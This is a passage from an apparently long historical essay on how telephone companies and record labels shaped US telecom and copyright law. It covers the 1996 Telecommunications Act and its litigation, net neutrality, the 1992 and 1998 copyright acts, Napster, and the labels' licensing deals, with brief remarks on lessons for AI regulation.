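### The bargain of 1996

The publishers' clause was a small part of a very large law. The Bells mainly wanted to enter long distance, which the 1982 decree had closed to them, and AT&T and MCI wanted to enter the local markets that the Bells controlled. The Act let each side enter the other's market if it met certain conditions.

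Sections 251 and 252 required every carrier to connect its network to others. Incumbent local companies also had to let competitors connect at any technically feasible point, install equipment in the incumbents' buildings, buy services at wholesale prices for resale, and lease parts of the network separately, which is called unbundling. The incumbent and the competitor were to negotiate terms first. If they disagreed, either could ask the state's regulator to arbitrate, but only from the 135th to the 160th day after the competitor asked to negotiate. The regulator had to settle all remaining issues within nine months of the competitor's request.

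Section 271 set out the Bells' reward, which was permission to sell long distance. A Bell could do so outside its own region at once. Inside its region, it needed the FCC's approval state by state and had to satisfy a 14-item checklist that included leased lines, leased switching, directory listings and access to emergency calls. It generally also had to show that it had an agreement with a competitor that used mainly its own equipment. The long-distance carriers had wanted the Justice Department to decide when a local market was open enough. Congress gave the decision to the FCC but told it to give the department's view substantial weight.

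A Bell had to open its local network before it could sell long-distance service in its home market. The FCC rejected the first five applications, in 1997 and 1998. SBC, one of the Bells, responded by suing to strike down section 271. A federal judge in Texas ruled on December 31, 1997, that the section unconstitutionally singled out the Bells, but an appeals court reversed him in September 1998. The FCC granted its first approval, for New York, in December 1999, and its last, for Arizona, in December 2003.

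### Leasing a line at a regulated price

A telephone line has several parts. The loop is the wire from a customer's home to the local exchange, the switch directs the call, and transport carries it between exchanges. A competitor could lease a loop from the incumbent and connect it to its own switch, or lease all the parts together, a combination known as the platform. With the platform, the competitor needed no equipment of its own, because it billed the customer while the incumbent's wires and switches still carried the calls.

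Resale was simpler than leasing the platform, but competitors earned much less from it. The resale price was the retail price minus the costs the incumbent avoided by not serving the customer itself, such as billing and marketing. If a household pays $30 a month and those costs are 20 percent of the price, a reseller pays $24 and keeps $6. A competitor that leases the same line through the platform, at $13 for the loop and $5 for switching and transport, pays $18 and keeps $12. Competitors using the platform could also collect the fees that long-distance carriers paid to reach the customer.

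The outcome therefore depended on how regulators set the $18. The Act required a price based on cost and allowed a reasonable profit, but it ruled out the traditional method, which calculated a return on what the company had actually invested. The FCC instead based the price on what the part would cost an efficient company using the best available technology, given the existing locations of the exchanges. Suppose a line cost $1,200 to install, an efficient company could now build it for $900, and a year's use is priced at 12 percent of the cost. The old method gives $12 a month and the FCC's gives $9.

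The Bells objected that these prices were below their real costs, and that no one would build a network while renting one was cheaper. Competitors replied that the incumbents had built their networks as protected monopolies, so their historical costs included years of inefficiency. Both arguments have some merit, since low prices discourage building and prices based on historical costs make new entrants pay for the incumbents' inefficiency.

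### The litigation

The FCC issued its rules in August 1996, six months after the Act, and the local companies sued at once. Many state regulators joined them because they wanted to set the prices themselves. State regulators had also sided with AT&T in the 1970s, in the dispute over customers' equipment. An appeals court suspended the pricing rules within weeks and struck them down in 1997.

In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled mostly against the local companies. The justices restored the FCC's power over the pricing method and upheld its rule that an incumbent could not separate equipment that was already connected, which made the platform practical. But they threw out the FCC's list of parts that incumbents had to lease. The Act required the FCC to consider whether lacking a part would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. The FCC had treated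 almost any increase in a competitor's cost as impairment, and the justices held that this put no limit on which parts incumbents had to lease.

The platform's survival then depended on that word. In May 2002 the local companies lost their Supreme Court challenge to the pricing method. Eleven days later they won their D.C. Circuit challenge to the list of network parts they had to lease to competitors.

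| FCC's list | How the FCC judged impairment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Almost any extra cost counted | Supreme Court struck it down, 1999 |
| 1999 | A mostly uniform national finding | D.C. Circuit struck it down, 2002 |
| 2003 | States to decide on switching, market by market | D.C. Circuit struck it down, 2004 |
| 2005 | No impairment without leased switching | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2006 |

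In 2002 the judges faulted the FCC for ignoring differences between markets and for counting costs that a new firm in any industry would face. The FCC tried to meet the first criticism by letting state regulators decide market by market, but the judges ruled in March 2004 that it could not hand that decision to the states. In June the Bush administration declined to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In July AT&T announced that it would stop seeking new household customers.

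The FCC voted three to two in December 2004 to stop requiring incumbents to offer the platform, and the new rules took effect the following March. Existing household customers had 12 months to move off it, as Internet News' *FCC Grants Bells More Local Relief* reported. Michael Copps, a commissioner who dissented, said the decision "effectively dismantles wireline competition". Competitors could still lease plain loops at regulated prices in most places.

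The companies had meanwhile won a second protection in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko* (2004). The Trinko law firm bought its local service from AT&T, which leased lines from Verizon. The firm sued Verizon under antitrust law, alleging that Verizon filled its rivals' orders late or badly to drive away their customers. The Supreme Court held that a failure to share a network as the 1996 Act required did not by itself violate antitrust law. The justices reasoned that antitrust enforcement adds little where a regulator already supervises access.

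The 2004 Trinko decision removed much of the antitrust risk that the old AT&T had faced when it obstructed competitors. After it, a competitor that was refused a connection had to turn mainly to the FCC, which was reducing what incumbents had to share. So the Act that opened the local networks also helped protect their owners from the kind of suit that had broken up the Bell System.

### Competitors' market share and the mergers

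In 1997, the first full year after the Act, incumbents supplied barely 1 percent of their lines to other carriers. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008) covers the platform's later growth and decline.

| Date | Competitors' share of all lines | Lines leased with switching |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 4.3% | 0.5m |
| June 2002 | 11.5% | 7.5m |
| June 2004 | 17.8% | 17.1m |
| June 2005 | 19.1% | 14.6m |
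| December 2006 | 17.1% | 7.1m |
| December 2007 | 18.1% | 5.5m |

Competitors' overall share barely fell, which seems to contradict the claim that the FCC had dismantled competition. But changes in how the FCC counted lines make the share hard to compare over time. From June 2005 the FCC also counted small carriers, which raised the competitors' share. It also moved the lines of competitors that had merged with an incumbent into the incumbent's column, which lowered it. The shift from competitors that rented lines to competitors that had their own wires is clearer. Between June 2004 and the end of 2007, competitors lost more than 11 million platform lines, which they rented from the incumbents, while the lines they ran over cable television networks rose from 3.3 million to 8.4 million.

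Two of the regional companies bought the two largest users of the platform. SBC bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI two months later. The new AT&T then bought BellSouth at the end of 2006. By then the seven regional companies of 1984 had become three, and Verizon also included General Telephone, the independent company that had not been part of the break-up.

The incumbents were nonetheless losing customers. Their retail lines fell by 51 million, from 181 million at the end of 1999 to 130 million at the end of 2007, but competitors gained only about 20 million. Most of the rest disappeared as people came to rely on mobile phones, which had 249 million subscriptions by then, and gave up second lines once broadband replaced dial-up internet access. AT&T and Verizon owned the two largest mobile networks, so they recovered much of what they lost on landlines.

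### Net neutrality: a victory that brought a stricter rule

The next fight concerned broadband. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. Under US law, providers of a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms and whose prices the FCC can regulate, while providers of an "information service" face few duties. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 it did the same for broadband over telephone lines.

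In December 2010 the FCC adopted a fairly light rule without changing broadband's legal category. Providers had to disclose how they managed traffic and could not block lawful websites. Fixed-line providers also could not discriminate unreasonably between websites, but mobile providers were exempt from that requirement. AT&T, which had taken part in the negotiations, said it could accept the result, but Verizon sued.

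Verizon won in January 2014. The D.C. Circuit held that the bans on blocking and discrimination treated broadband providers as common carriers, which the FCC could not do without classifying them that way. The judges left the disclosure duty in place. The FCC could now write a weaker rule or move broadband into the stricter common-carrier category.

The FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, who had once run the cable and mobile industries' trade associations, first proposed the weaker option, which would have allowed providers to sell faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms. Almost four million public comments followed, most of them hostile, and in November 2014 President Obama called for classifying broadband as a common-carrier service. In January 2015 Republican leaders in Congress offered a compromise that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid priority without that classification,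 but by then Democrats saw no reason to accept it. In February the FCC voted three to two to make broadband a common-carrier service. It banned the same three practices, for mobile as well as fixed service, and added a general standard of conduct. The D.C. Circuit upheld the whole rule in 2016.

This looks like a clear case of obstruction backfiring. Verizon's suit was certainly necessary to this outcome, since the FCC would have had little reason to reopen the matter if the 2010 rule had stood, but it was not sufficient. Without the public campaign and the president's statement, the suit might well have produced the weaker rule, and Verizon would have looked shrewd. In terms of the earlier calculation about delay, Verizon misjudged *x*, the cost of the later rule.

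A new FCC majority voted to repeal the rule in December 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018, three years after the rule itself did.

### The states step in

The repeal order also barred states from adopting their own rules. In *Mozilla Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but struck down this blanket ban. The majority reasoned that an agency without power to regulate a field generally cannot forbid others to regulate it, and the FCC had just declared that it lacked the authority to impose such duties on broadband providers. A provider could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal policy. Developers and states now dispute much the same question over AI laws.

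California had passed its own law in September 2018, and the Justice Department sued within hours. The state held off enforcing the law while the courts considered the repeal. The Biden administration dropped the suit in February 2021. A federal judge refused the industry's separate request to block the law, and it took effect that March. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2022, with reasoning similar to that in Mozilla.

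California went further than the FCC had in 2015 on zero-rating, the practice of exempting chosen services from a customer's data limit. The FCC had judged zero-rating case by case, whereas California banned providers from doing it for a fee or for only some services in a category. AT&T responded by ending its paid zero-rating nationwide, saying that the internet does not stop at state borders.

In 2021 New York passed a law requiring broadband providers to offer low-income households service for about $15 a month. The providers sued, and in 2024 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law. The judges reasoned that when the FCC classified broadband as an information service, it gave up the power over prices that would have let it override the states. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024. The industry had succeeded in avoiding federal common-carrier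 status, but this exposed it to state price regulation, a kind of regulation the FCC had expressly chosen not to impose in 2015.

The FCC restored the 2015 approach in April 2024, but the Sixth Circuit struck it down in *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (January 2025). Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service. The groups defending the rule chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court. A future FCC will find it hard to bring the rule back without new legislation, so the ruling is a more durable victory for the companies than the 2017 repeal.

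After 14 years, the providers got the federal outcome Verizon had sought in its suit, but California, Washington, Oregon and a few other states still have net neutrality laws. A single national rule as mild as the one from 2010 might have suited the providers better, though it might not have lasted. Some of them seem to have preferred a national rule, since AT&T ran newspaper advertisements in January 2018 calling for a federal law on net neutrality.

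### Who shaped the lasting rules

The Bells had more influence on local telephone service than anyone else. Their first demand was entry into long distance, and by the end of 2003 they had it in every state. By December 2007 they were the long-distance carrier on 60 percent of their own retail lines, partly because they had bought AT&T and MCI. The duty they most disliked, to lease the complete platform at the FCC's price, lasted less than ten years. The long-distance companies, which had bargained over the same law, got a right of access but then lost the part they relied on.

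The Bells benefited from both bargaining and litigation. They could not have entered long distance through obstruction alone, because the 1982 decree would have remained in force. They also could not have removed the platform by bargaining in 1996, when Congress was unlikely to open long distance to the Bells without opening local service to their competitors. The litigation worked because the Act contained a loosely worded limit on unbundling that judges could enforce against the FCC. A more precise statute would have given the Bells fewer grounds to challenge the FCC's rules.

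Europe's experience supports the view that the litigation made a difference. The European Union required its telephone companies to lease loops to rivals from January 2001 and kept the requirement, and rivals in Britain were using more than five million such lines by the end of 2009. But American regulators also had a better reason to stop requiring leasing, because cable networks reached far more homes in the United States than in most of Europe.

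In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler draws lessons for AI legislation from the 1996 Act. He argues that the Act was right to focus on who controlled the network's bottlenecks instead of trying to predict the technology, and right to give an expert agency the job of opening them. But "scale won", he writes. The old AT&T largely reassembled itself, cable companies consolidated, and the Act did not address the emerging internet. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance, and that regulators should secure fair access to essential inputs before they do anything else.

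The economist Robert Crandall reached a different conclusion in *Competition and Chaos* (2005), also from the Brookings Institution. He thought that forced leasing had wasted years and a great deal of capital, and that the useful competition came from cable and mobile companies with their own networks. Justice Stephen Breyer had made a similar point in the Iowa Utilities Board case, writing that meaningful competition would probably emerge "in the unshared, not in the shared, portions of the enterprise".

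The FCC's figures support Crandall's account of where lasting competition came from. They don't show that leasing was useless, because a competitor that rents lines may later build its own, and the rules changed before most had the chance. Wheeler's argument about ownership is stronger, since most of the Bell System's local lines ended up with two companies that also owned the largest mobile networks. But his remedy depends on an agency that can hold its position for many years. The FCC changed its leasing rules three times in nine years. Its classification of broadband changed four times between 2015 and 2025, counting the courts' reversal, and the companies it regulated had the lawyers and money to wait for the next change.

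## 1987 to 1998: Record companies help write two digital copyright laws

The Bells bargained over the 1996 Act and then went to court to remove the parts they disliked. Record companies helped negotiate two federal laws on digital copying between 1989 and 1998, despite their reputation for going straight to court. Both laws passed before most people had played a music file on a computer.

In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape (DAT). A copy of an ordinary cassette sounds worse than the original, but a digital copy matches its source, so one album could supply good copies to any number of people. Composers and record companies first tried to keep DAT recorders off the American consumer market, as Litman (2006) recounts in *Digital Copyright*. Jessica Litman, a law professor, joined the campaign against the 1998 law, so she writes as a participant as well as a scholar.

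The record companies could not count on winning in court. In 1984 the Supreme Court had allowed Sony to keep selling video recorders because the machines had substantial lawful uses. These included some home recording that counted as fair use, which permits limited copying without the copyright owner's permission. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the legal status of home copying ambiguous.

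The record companies therefore settled with the electronics manufacturers at a meeting in Athens in 1989. They agreed that recorders would include a system to limit copying and that the record industry would seek a law that added royalties (Peters 2025, *The Past is Prologue*). Songwriters and music publishers had not signed the agreement, and it contained no royalty for them. In July 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony to stop the sale of the recorders. The songwriters used the lawsuit to get into the bargain, and by June 1991 all the parties had a deal that paid songwriters too.

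### The Audio Home Recording Act

The deal became the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, which President Bush signed on 28 October. The act required every consumer digital audio recorder to include the Serial Copy Management System, which reads a code that accompanies the music. If the code identifies the source as an original, such as a shop-bought CD, the recorder makes the copy and labels it as a copy. If the source is already a copy, the recorder does not copy it. The owner of a CD could make digital tapes of it for ten friends, but the friends could not make digital copies of their tapes.

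Manufacturers and importers also had to pay a royalty of 2 percent of the price of each recorder, normally capped at $8, and 3 percent of the price of blank digital tapes and discs. Record companies and performers shared two-thirds of the money, and songwriters and publishers shared the rest. Selling a million recorders in a year would have raised at most about $8m, plus the royalty on tapes and discs.

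In return, copyright owners gave up the right to sue manufacturers for selling the recorders, and consumers for using digital recorders or ordinary cassettes to copy music for noncommercial purposes. Litman notes that the second concession seemed small, since suing people for home taping would have been unpopular and close to impossible.

DAT sold poorly in the United States. Litman suspects that the copy limits were part of the reason, because they took away the one thing a digital recorder did better than a cassette deck.

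### Computers and the first popular MP3 player

The Act covered a machine only if its maker had designed or marketed the recording function mainly for copying music. Personal computers record mostly other things, so they were exempt from both the copy controls and the royalties. The exemption was deliberate. A participant in the negotiations later said in an affidavit that the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the bill without it.

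The exemption looked harmless because home modems were so slow. Four minutes of CD-quality music takes up about 339 million bits, and a good home modem in 1992 carried 14,400 bits a second, so sending one song would have taken about six and a half hours. Exhibits at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1991) concerned rival formats for digital cassettes and small discs. However, the Congressional Research Service (1992) reported a warning from critics that the bills still had problems of definition.

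By 1998 the MP3 format could shrink a music file to about a twelfth of its size with little loss of quality, and modems were about four times faster, so the same song now took under nine minutes to transfer. That year Diamond Multimedia announced the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music copied from the owner's computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade association, sued because the Rio had no copy-control system and Diamond paid no royalty. The trial judge thought the Act covered the Rio but, according to the legal digest Internet Library, refused to block sales because royalties could make up for any harm.

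The Ninth Circuit ruled in June 1999 that the Act did not cover it at all. O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, worked through the definitions one inside another:

1. A device falls under the Act only if it can copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast.
2. A digital musical recording is an object that holds only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a CD or a tape.
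3. A computer's hard drive also holds programs and documents, so it is not a digital musical recording.
4. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, and could not record broadcasts, so the Act did not apply.

The trial judge had objected that any recorder could then escape the law if the music first passed through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but said the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". He also compared copying one's own files to a portable player with recording a television programme to watch later, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1984.

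Peters, who is general counsel of the record label Empire, criticises the ruling as highly technical. But a victory would have given the record companies little control over copying. MP3 files generally carried no code marking them as originals or copies, and the copy-control system treats music without a code as an original. A Rio that included the system would still have accepted these files. The record companies would have gained a royalty of up to $4 on a $200 player. Fifty million such players would have raised up to $200m for labels, performers, songwriters and publishers to share. That is a significant sum, but it would not have prevented anyone from copying music on a computer, because the industry had agreed to leave computers out of the 1992 law to get it passed.

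### Bargaining over the internet

The second law began in 1995 with a White Paper from a government working group under Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents. The White Paper proposed banning devices that defeat copy protection. It also argued that online services were already liable when their customers used them to infringe copyright, and recommended leaving this unchanged. Copyright owners liked both positions, but telephone companies and internet providers feared ruinous damages, especially after the Church of Scientology sued several providers whose customers had posted its secret documents. By the summer of 1996 the bill had stalled.

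Lehman then took his proposals to a diplomatic conference in Geneva that December, expecting a treaty to oblige Congress to act. The other governments weakened the proposals. The final treaty required countries to provide effective remedies against people who break copy protection in order to infringe copyright, and American law arguably did so already. The copyright industries still asked Congress for a much wider ban in the name of implementing the treaty.

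Litman points out that each side in such talks treats current law as the baseline, so each has a reason to claim that the law already favours it. On 4 September 1997 the RIAA told senators that existing copyright law was flexible enough for the internet and that providers needed no exemption. Two weeks later it told a House subcommittee that internet piracy made new rules on copy protection urgent.

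The providers refused to let the bill pass unless it protected them. After more than three months of talks they reached a deal with the copyright owners, and the Senate passed the bill by 99 votes to 0. In the House, libraries, universities and electronics manufacturers won a hearing from the Commerce Committee and pressed for a fair-use exception to the ban. The record companies, film studios and publishers resisted until the night before the committee's vote, and after midnight they accepted a periodic government review that could exempt particular kinds of work from the ban. President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on 28 October 1998, six years after the earlier law. The bill had grown from about 3,000 words to nearly 30,000.

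| Group | Main demand | Result in the 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Record companies, film studios, publishers | A ban on breaking copy protection, and liability for online services | The ban, with narrow exceptions; a duty on services to remove infringing files |
| Telephone companies and internet providers | No liability for their customers' infringement | Safe harbours, with conditions |
| Electronics manufacturers | No duty to support every new protection system | A clause that broadly says so |
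| Software companies | Freedom to analyse programs to make compatible ones | A narrow exception |
| Libraries and universities | Fair use as a defence to the ban | The periodic review, and a right to inspect works before buying them |

Individual internet users had no representative in the talks between the providers and the copyright owners. When a congressional aide suggested protecting people who unknowingly viewed infringing material, neither side wanted the clause. Mitch Glazier, the chief counsel who managed the bill for the House subcommittee, became an RIAA lobbyist shortly after it passed. People who study regulatory capture look for such moves between government and industry, though this one does not show that he wrote the law for a future employer.

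### Section 1201: the ban on breaking locks

Section 1201 distinguishes two kinds of technical lock. An access control, such as a password, restricts who can open a work. A copy control prevents people who can open the work from copying it. The Act forbids anyone to break an access control but does not forbid individuals to break a copy control, because the copy may be a fair use, and a person who copies unlawfully is already liable for infringement. However, it bans making and selling tools that break either kind. Few people can write such tools themselves, so Litman argues that their freedom to break copy controls is mostly theoretical.

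Copyright owners defended the ban by comparing a person who breaks a digital lock to a burglar. Fair use might let a reader quote from a book, they said, but not steal it from the author's house. Litman replies that a homeowner's lock protects a legal right to keep people out, whereas copyright has never given an owner control over who reads a copy that someone has bought. A digital lock can also restrict access to things nobody owns, such as facts or works whose copyright has expired. The comparison is fair for someone who hacks into a service without paying, but weak for someone who wants to play a disc they bought on an unapproved machine.

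The film studios benefited at once, because they scrambled the contents of their DVDs and licensed the unscrambling software only to approved manufacturers. Amateur programmers who wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system, wrote a program to unscramble them and put it online. The studios sued, and in 2000 a federal court ruled that fair use was no defence.

The Act made it illegal to break such a lock, but the record companies had not yet built one. Music on CDs was unprotected, and anyone with the right software could turn it into MP3 files. In December 1998 the companies set up the Secure Digital Music Initiative with software and electronics firms to design a protected format. They spent its first months demanding that players block MP3 files and arguing over whose patented system to adopt. A year later they still had no complete standard and no protected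 music on sale. Litman thinks they could have quickly released any of the available formats, or sold MP3 files themselves while they designed a better one.

### Section 512: the safe harbours

Section 512 protects online services from liability when they merely carry data, store temporary copies to speed up delivery, host customers' files or link to material elsewhere. A host keeps its protection only if it removes files it knows are infringing and promptly removes a file after the copyright owner sends a proper notice. Under this procedure, called notice and takedown, copyright owners can get a file removed without suing. Hosts do not have to check everything their customers post. Under section 512(h), a copyright owner can also have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering a service to identify a customer accused of infringement.

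For the record companies this was a retreat from the White Paper's position, but a smaller one than it appears, because the safe harbours were similar to an earlier court ruling. In one of the Scientology cases, a judge had held that a provider was not directly liable for what its customers posted, but could be liable if it knew the material was on its server.

Notice and takedown was designed for infringing music stored on a company's server. With Napster and its successors, the songs stayed on users' computers, so internet providers had nothing to remove. In 2002 and 2003 the RIAA used section 512(h) subpoenas to demand the names of two Verizon customers who appeared to be trading music through programs such as KaZaA. Verizon refused. The RIAA won two lower-court decisions, but the D.C. Circuit overturned both (Ginsburg, 2003). It held that these subpoenas can go only to a provider that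 stores the infringing material, not to one that just carries it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2003).

According to WilmerHale (2004), another law firm, the D.C. Circuit found no sign in the Act's history that Congress had foreseen people exchanging files directly. The lower court had conceded that this kind of file-sharing was "not even a glimmer in anyone's eye" in 1998. The RIAA (2004) told the Supreme Court that the Act did address piracy over file-sharing networks and that the appeals court had "effectively repealed" Congress's solution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. One of Verizon's lawyers, who had negotiated the Act with the RIAA, said that the D.C. Circuit had read it as the parties intended.

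### Litman's case against negotiated laws

Litman thinks both laws failed because of the way Congress makes copyright law. Since the early twentieth century, Congress has asked the affected industries to negotiate a text and then passed what they agreed on. No industry will agree to a bill that leaves it worse off, so the negotiators look for a gain they can share, usually at the expense of someone absent. They settle disputes by writing narrow exceptions for named activities. When technology changes, the exceptions no longer fit, and firms that did not exist during the talks have no exception that covers them.

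The record industry had itself once been left out of drafting a copyright law. In 1905 the Librarian of Congress invited composers, publishers and others to draft a new law, but not the makers of phonographs and piano rolls. The resulting bill would have let composers forbid recordings of their songs. The phonograph companies protested to Congress until they got a compulsory licence in 1909, which let them record songs for a set fee.

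Litman grants that the method has advantages, since the negotiators know their industries far better than legislators do and have to live with the result. She also found that bills drafted without the industries' consent have almost always failed. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) set out her argument before either digital law passed, so the two laws are a fair test of it.

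The claim that these laws favour whoever negotiates them fits the industries well, but the public less well. The computer makers demanded an exemption in 1992 and got one, while the electronics manufacturers accepted copy controls and royalties. Consumers took no part in either negotiation. In 1991 they still gained protection from lawsuits, because the electronics manufacturers did not want their customers to be at risk, but in 1998 the internet providers secured protection only for themselves. An absent group did well when one of the negotiating parties would have lost money by leaving it out, and badly otherwise.

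Litman's claim that negotiated laws are hostile to newcomers fits the 1998 ban on circumvention, as the Linux programmers found. But Diamond benefited from gaps in the 1992 bargain, in which it had no part, and YouTube, launched in 2005, could rely on a safe harbour written before it existed. The outcomes differed because of which clauses the negotiators wrote narrowly. The 1992 law defined manufacturers' duties so narrowly that a new kind of device fell outside them. The 1998 ban was broad and its exceptions narrow, so it covered new uses. The safe harbours were long and complicated, but they covered general activities such as hosting and linking, so new companies could qualify by meeting their conditions. As technology changed, narrow clauses therefore became less useful to those who depended on them, including the record companies under the 1992 law.

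Peters judges the 1992 bargain more favorably, crediting it with restoring some balance between the music and technology industries. But he too calls the Act basically a "dead letter", because music has moved away from tapes and discs and the American royalties are now nominal. He and Litman disagree mainly about whether to blame the bargain or the court.

A stronger objection to Litman is that no other way of writing the law would have foreseen file-sharing either. She answers that general principles would have let judges adapt the law to it. But general principles are hard to plan around. During the talks that led to the 1976 Copyright Act, schools and universities complained that fair use was too unpredictable to rely on, and internet providers wanted certainty in 1998 for the same reason. An industry deciding whether to join such talks couldn't choose the ideal statute anyway. The realistic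 alternative was usually no new law, which would have left the record companies without a ban on circumvention or a takedown procedure.

The record companies had considerable influence over the wording. In 1998 they won a broader ban than the treaty required and kept a fair-use defence out of it. However, they misjudged where people would keep music and how they would copy it. They expected recorders, protected discs and central servers, but the public used ordinary computers. The film studios gained more from the same 1998 law because DVDs were already the kind of protected disc the record companies had expected.

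The 1998 Act requires the Librarian of Congress to consider every three years whether particular kinds of work need an exemption from the ban on breaking access controls. Libraries and universities had bargained for this review. The Act provides no such review of the safe harbours, which the record companies would later want to change.

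## 1999 to 2026: Record companies sue, then license

Napster appeared in June 1999, eight months after President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old student, wrote it to help people find one another's MP3 files. Napster's servers held no music, so the Act's takedown procedure was of little use against it.

### How the central index created liability

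When a user logged on, Napster's program sent the company's servers a list of the songs in that user's shared folder, and the servers combined the lists into one index. Anyone who searched for a song saw which connected users had it. When the searcher picked one of those users, Napster supplied that user's internet address, and the file went directly from one computer to the other.

A&M Records and 17 other record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999, according to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's opinion explaining her order against the service. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order within days, and Napster kept growing until the court ruled on the appeal in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001).

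Napster copied no music itself, so the record companies had to prove that its users infringed copyright and that Napster was legally responsible for the infringement. The judges agreed on both points. Users infringed the right to copy songs by downloading them and the right to distribute songs by offering them to others. Napster argued that many users were only sampling music before buying it, or moving music they already owned between machines. According to EFF's legal summary, *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*, the court held that neither was fair use when it also made the files available to strangers.

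Napster's index connected it to its users' infringement. A company is liable for contributing to infringement if it knows about the infringement and materially helps. Napster had received notice of specific infringing files, and its software and index were the "site and facilities" users needed, according to Lexplug's case brief. A company is also liable if it profits from infringement that it could control. Napster could search its index and expel users, and infringing music drew the audience on which its future income depended.

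The record companies' earlier loss in the Rio case helped them against Napster. Napster claimed the protection that the 1992 home-recording law gives to consumers' noncommercial copying. The judges rejected the claim, citing their own Rio ruling that the law did not cover computers. If the industry had won the Rio case, Napster's users would have had a better argument for immunity.

The ruling let Napster keep operating but required the record companies to identify infringing files and Napster to block them as far as its index allowed. Users evaded the filter by misspelling titles. Napster took the service offline in July 2001 to improve the filter. Judge Patel demanded one that worked completely, and the free service never returned.

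Newer programs, such as KaZaA and Grokster, avoided a central index. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Grokster was not liable because the company could not see or block what its users exchanged. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005, holding that a company is liable if it promotes its product as a tool for infringement. By then file-sharers had been using such programs for years.

### The offer the labels refused

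Eight days after the appeal ruling, Napster (2001) publicly offered $1bn over five years. The major labels would share $150m a year according to the number of files users transferred, and independent labels and artists would get $50m a year. Napster said it had been presenting the plan to the majors for six months. According to CBS News' *Napster Settlement Offer Rejected*, Sony objected that $150m "does not make sense" for an industry with revenue of $40bn a year. The IFPI, the industry's international trade body, told Out-Law that Napster should stop the infringement before anyone discussed licences.

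Napster claimed 51 million users at the time, so the $200m a year it offered came to just under $4 per user. A CD cost about $14, so the payment would have made up for one lost sale per user every three or four years. This was a poor offer compared with CD sales, but the outcome was worse for the labels, because millions of people moved to services that paid nothing. Napster had no income, however, and could have paid only by charging people who were used to getting music free.

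Bertelsmann, the German media group that owned the label BMG, had already agreed in October 2000 to lend Napster money for a paid service, and BMG would leave the lawsuit once that service opened. Thomas Middelhoff, Bertelsmann's chief, urged the other labels to suspend their suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Offers Record Labels $1-Billion Deal*, but they refused.

Napster went bankrupt in June 2002, and a judge blocked its sale to Bertelsmann. Other labels and music publishers then sued Bertelsmann for keeping Napster alive. In 2006 and 2007 it paid Universal $60m, Warner $110m and the publishers $130m, and it also settled with EMI. Bertelsmann's early engagement with Napster cost it at least $300m. Napster needed every major catalogue to be worth paying for, so a licence from one label could not make it lawful, and the other labels could sue a label that backed it.

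### The labels' own services, and Apple's

The labels opened two subscription services in December 2001. Warner, BMG, EMI and the software company RealNetworks owned MusicNet, while Sony and Universal owned Pressplay. At launch, MusicNet had no music from Sony or Universal, and Pressplay had none from Warner or BMG. MusicNet subscribers paid about $10 a month for 100 streams and 100 downloads, and the downloads expired after 30 days. Neither service let subscribers move their downloads to a portable player.

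The Justice Department investigated whether the labels were using these ventures to hold back independent services. It closed the inquiry in December 2003 without finding harm to competition. By then, consumers had several other legal services. Patel was more suspicious, and in 2002 she let Napster look for evidence of copyright misuse, a defence that stops courts from enforcing a copyright while its owner is abusing it. Napster's bankruptcy ended that effort.

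Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 with music from all five major labels. The store at first worked only on Macs, which few people used, so the labels could treat it as a small experiment. Customers could buy any song for 99 cents, keep it, put it on an iPod and burn it to a CD. They bought a million songs in the first week.

The labels received roughly 70 cents from each sale, but Apple set the retail price. When they asked for higher prices on hits in 2005, Steve Jobs called them greedy and refused. The labels' demand for copy protection had strengthened his position, because the iPod was the only portable player that could play Apple's locked songs, and each purchase made it more expensive for a customer to switch to another player. When RealNetworks found a way to make its own songs play on iPods in 2004, Apple said it was considering its rights under the 1998 Act, which the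 labels had helped to write.

The labels recovered some control by giving up copy protection. EMI began selling unprotected songs in 2007, and all the majors were soon supplying them to Amazon, Apple's new rival. In January 2009 Apple accepted prices of 69 cents, 99 cents and $1.29 in return for unprotected songs from every major. The labels had taken nearly six years to win flexible prices.

### Suing the file-sharers

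The RIAA filed its first 261 lawsuits against individual file-sharers in September 2003 and had pursued about 35,000 people by the time it stopped bringing new cases in 2008. After the D.C. Circuit ended the use of fast subpoenas in December 2003, the RIAA sued unnamed defendants and asked judges to order internet providers to identify them. Most people settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, went to trial, and after three juries and an appeal she owed $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 a song.

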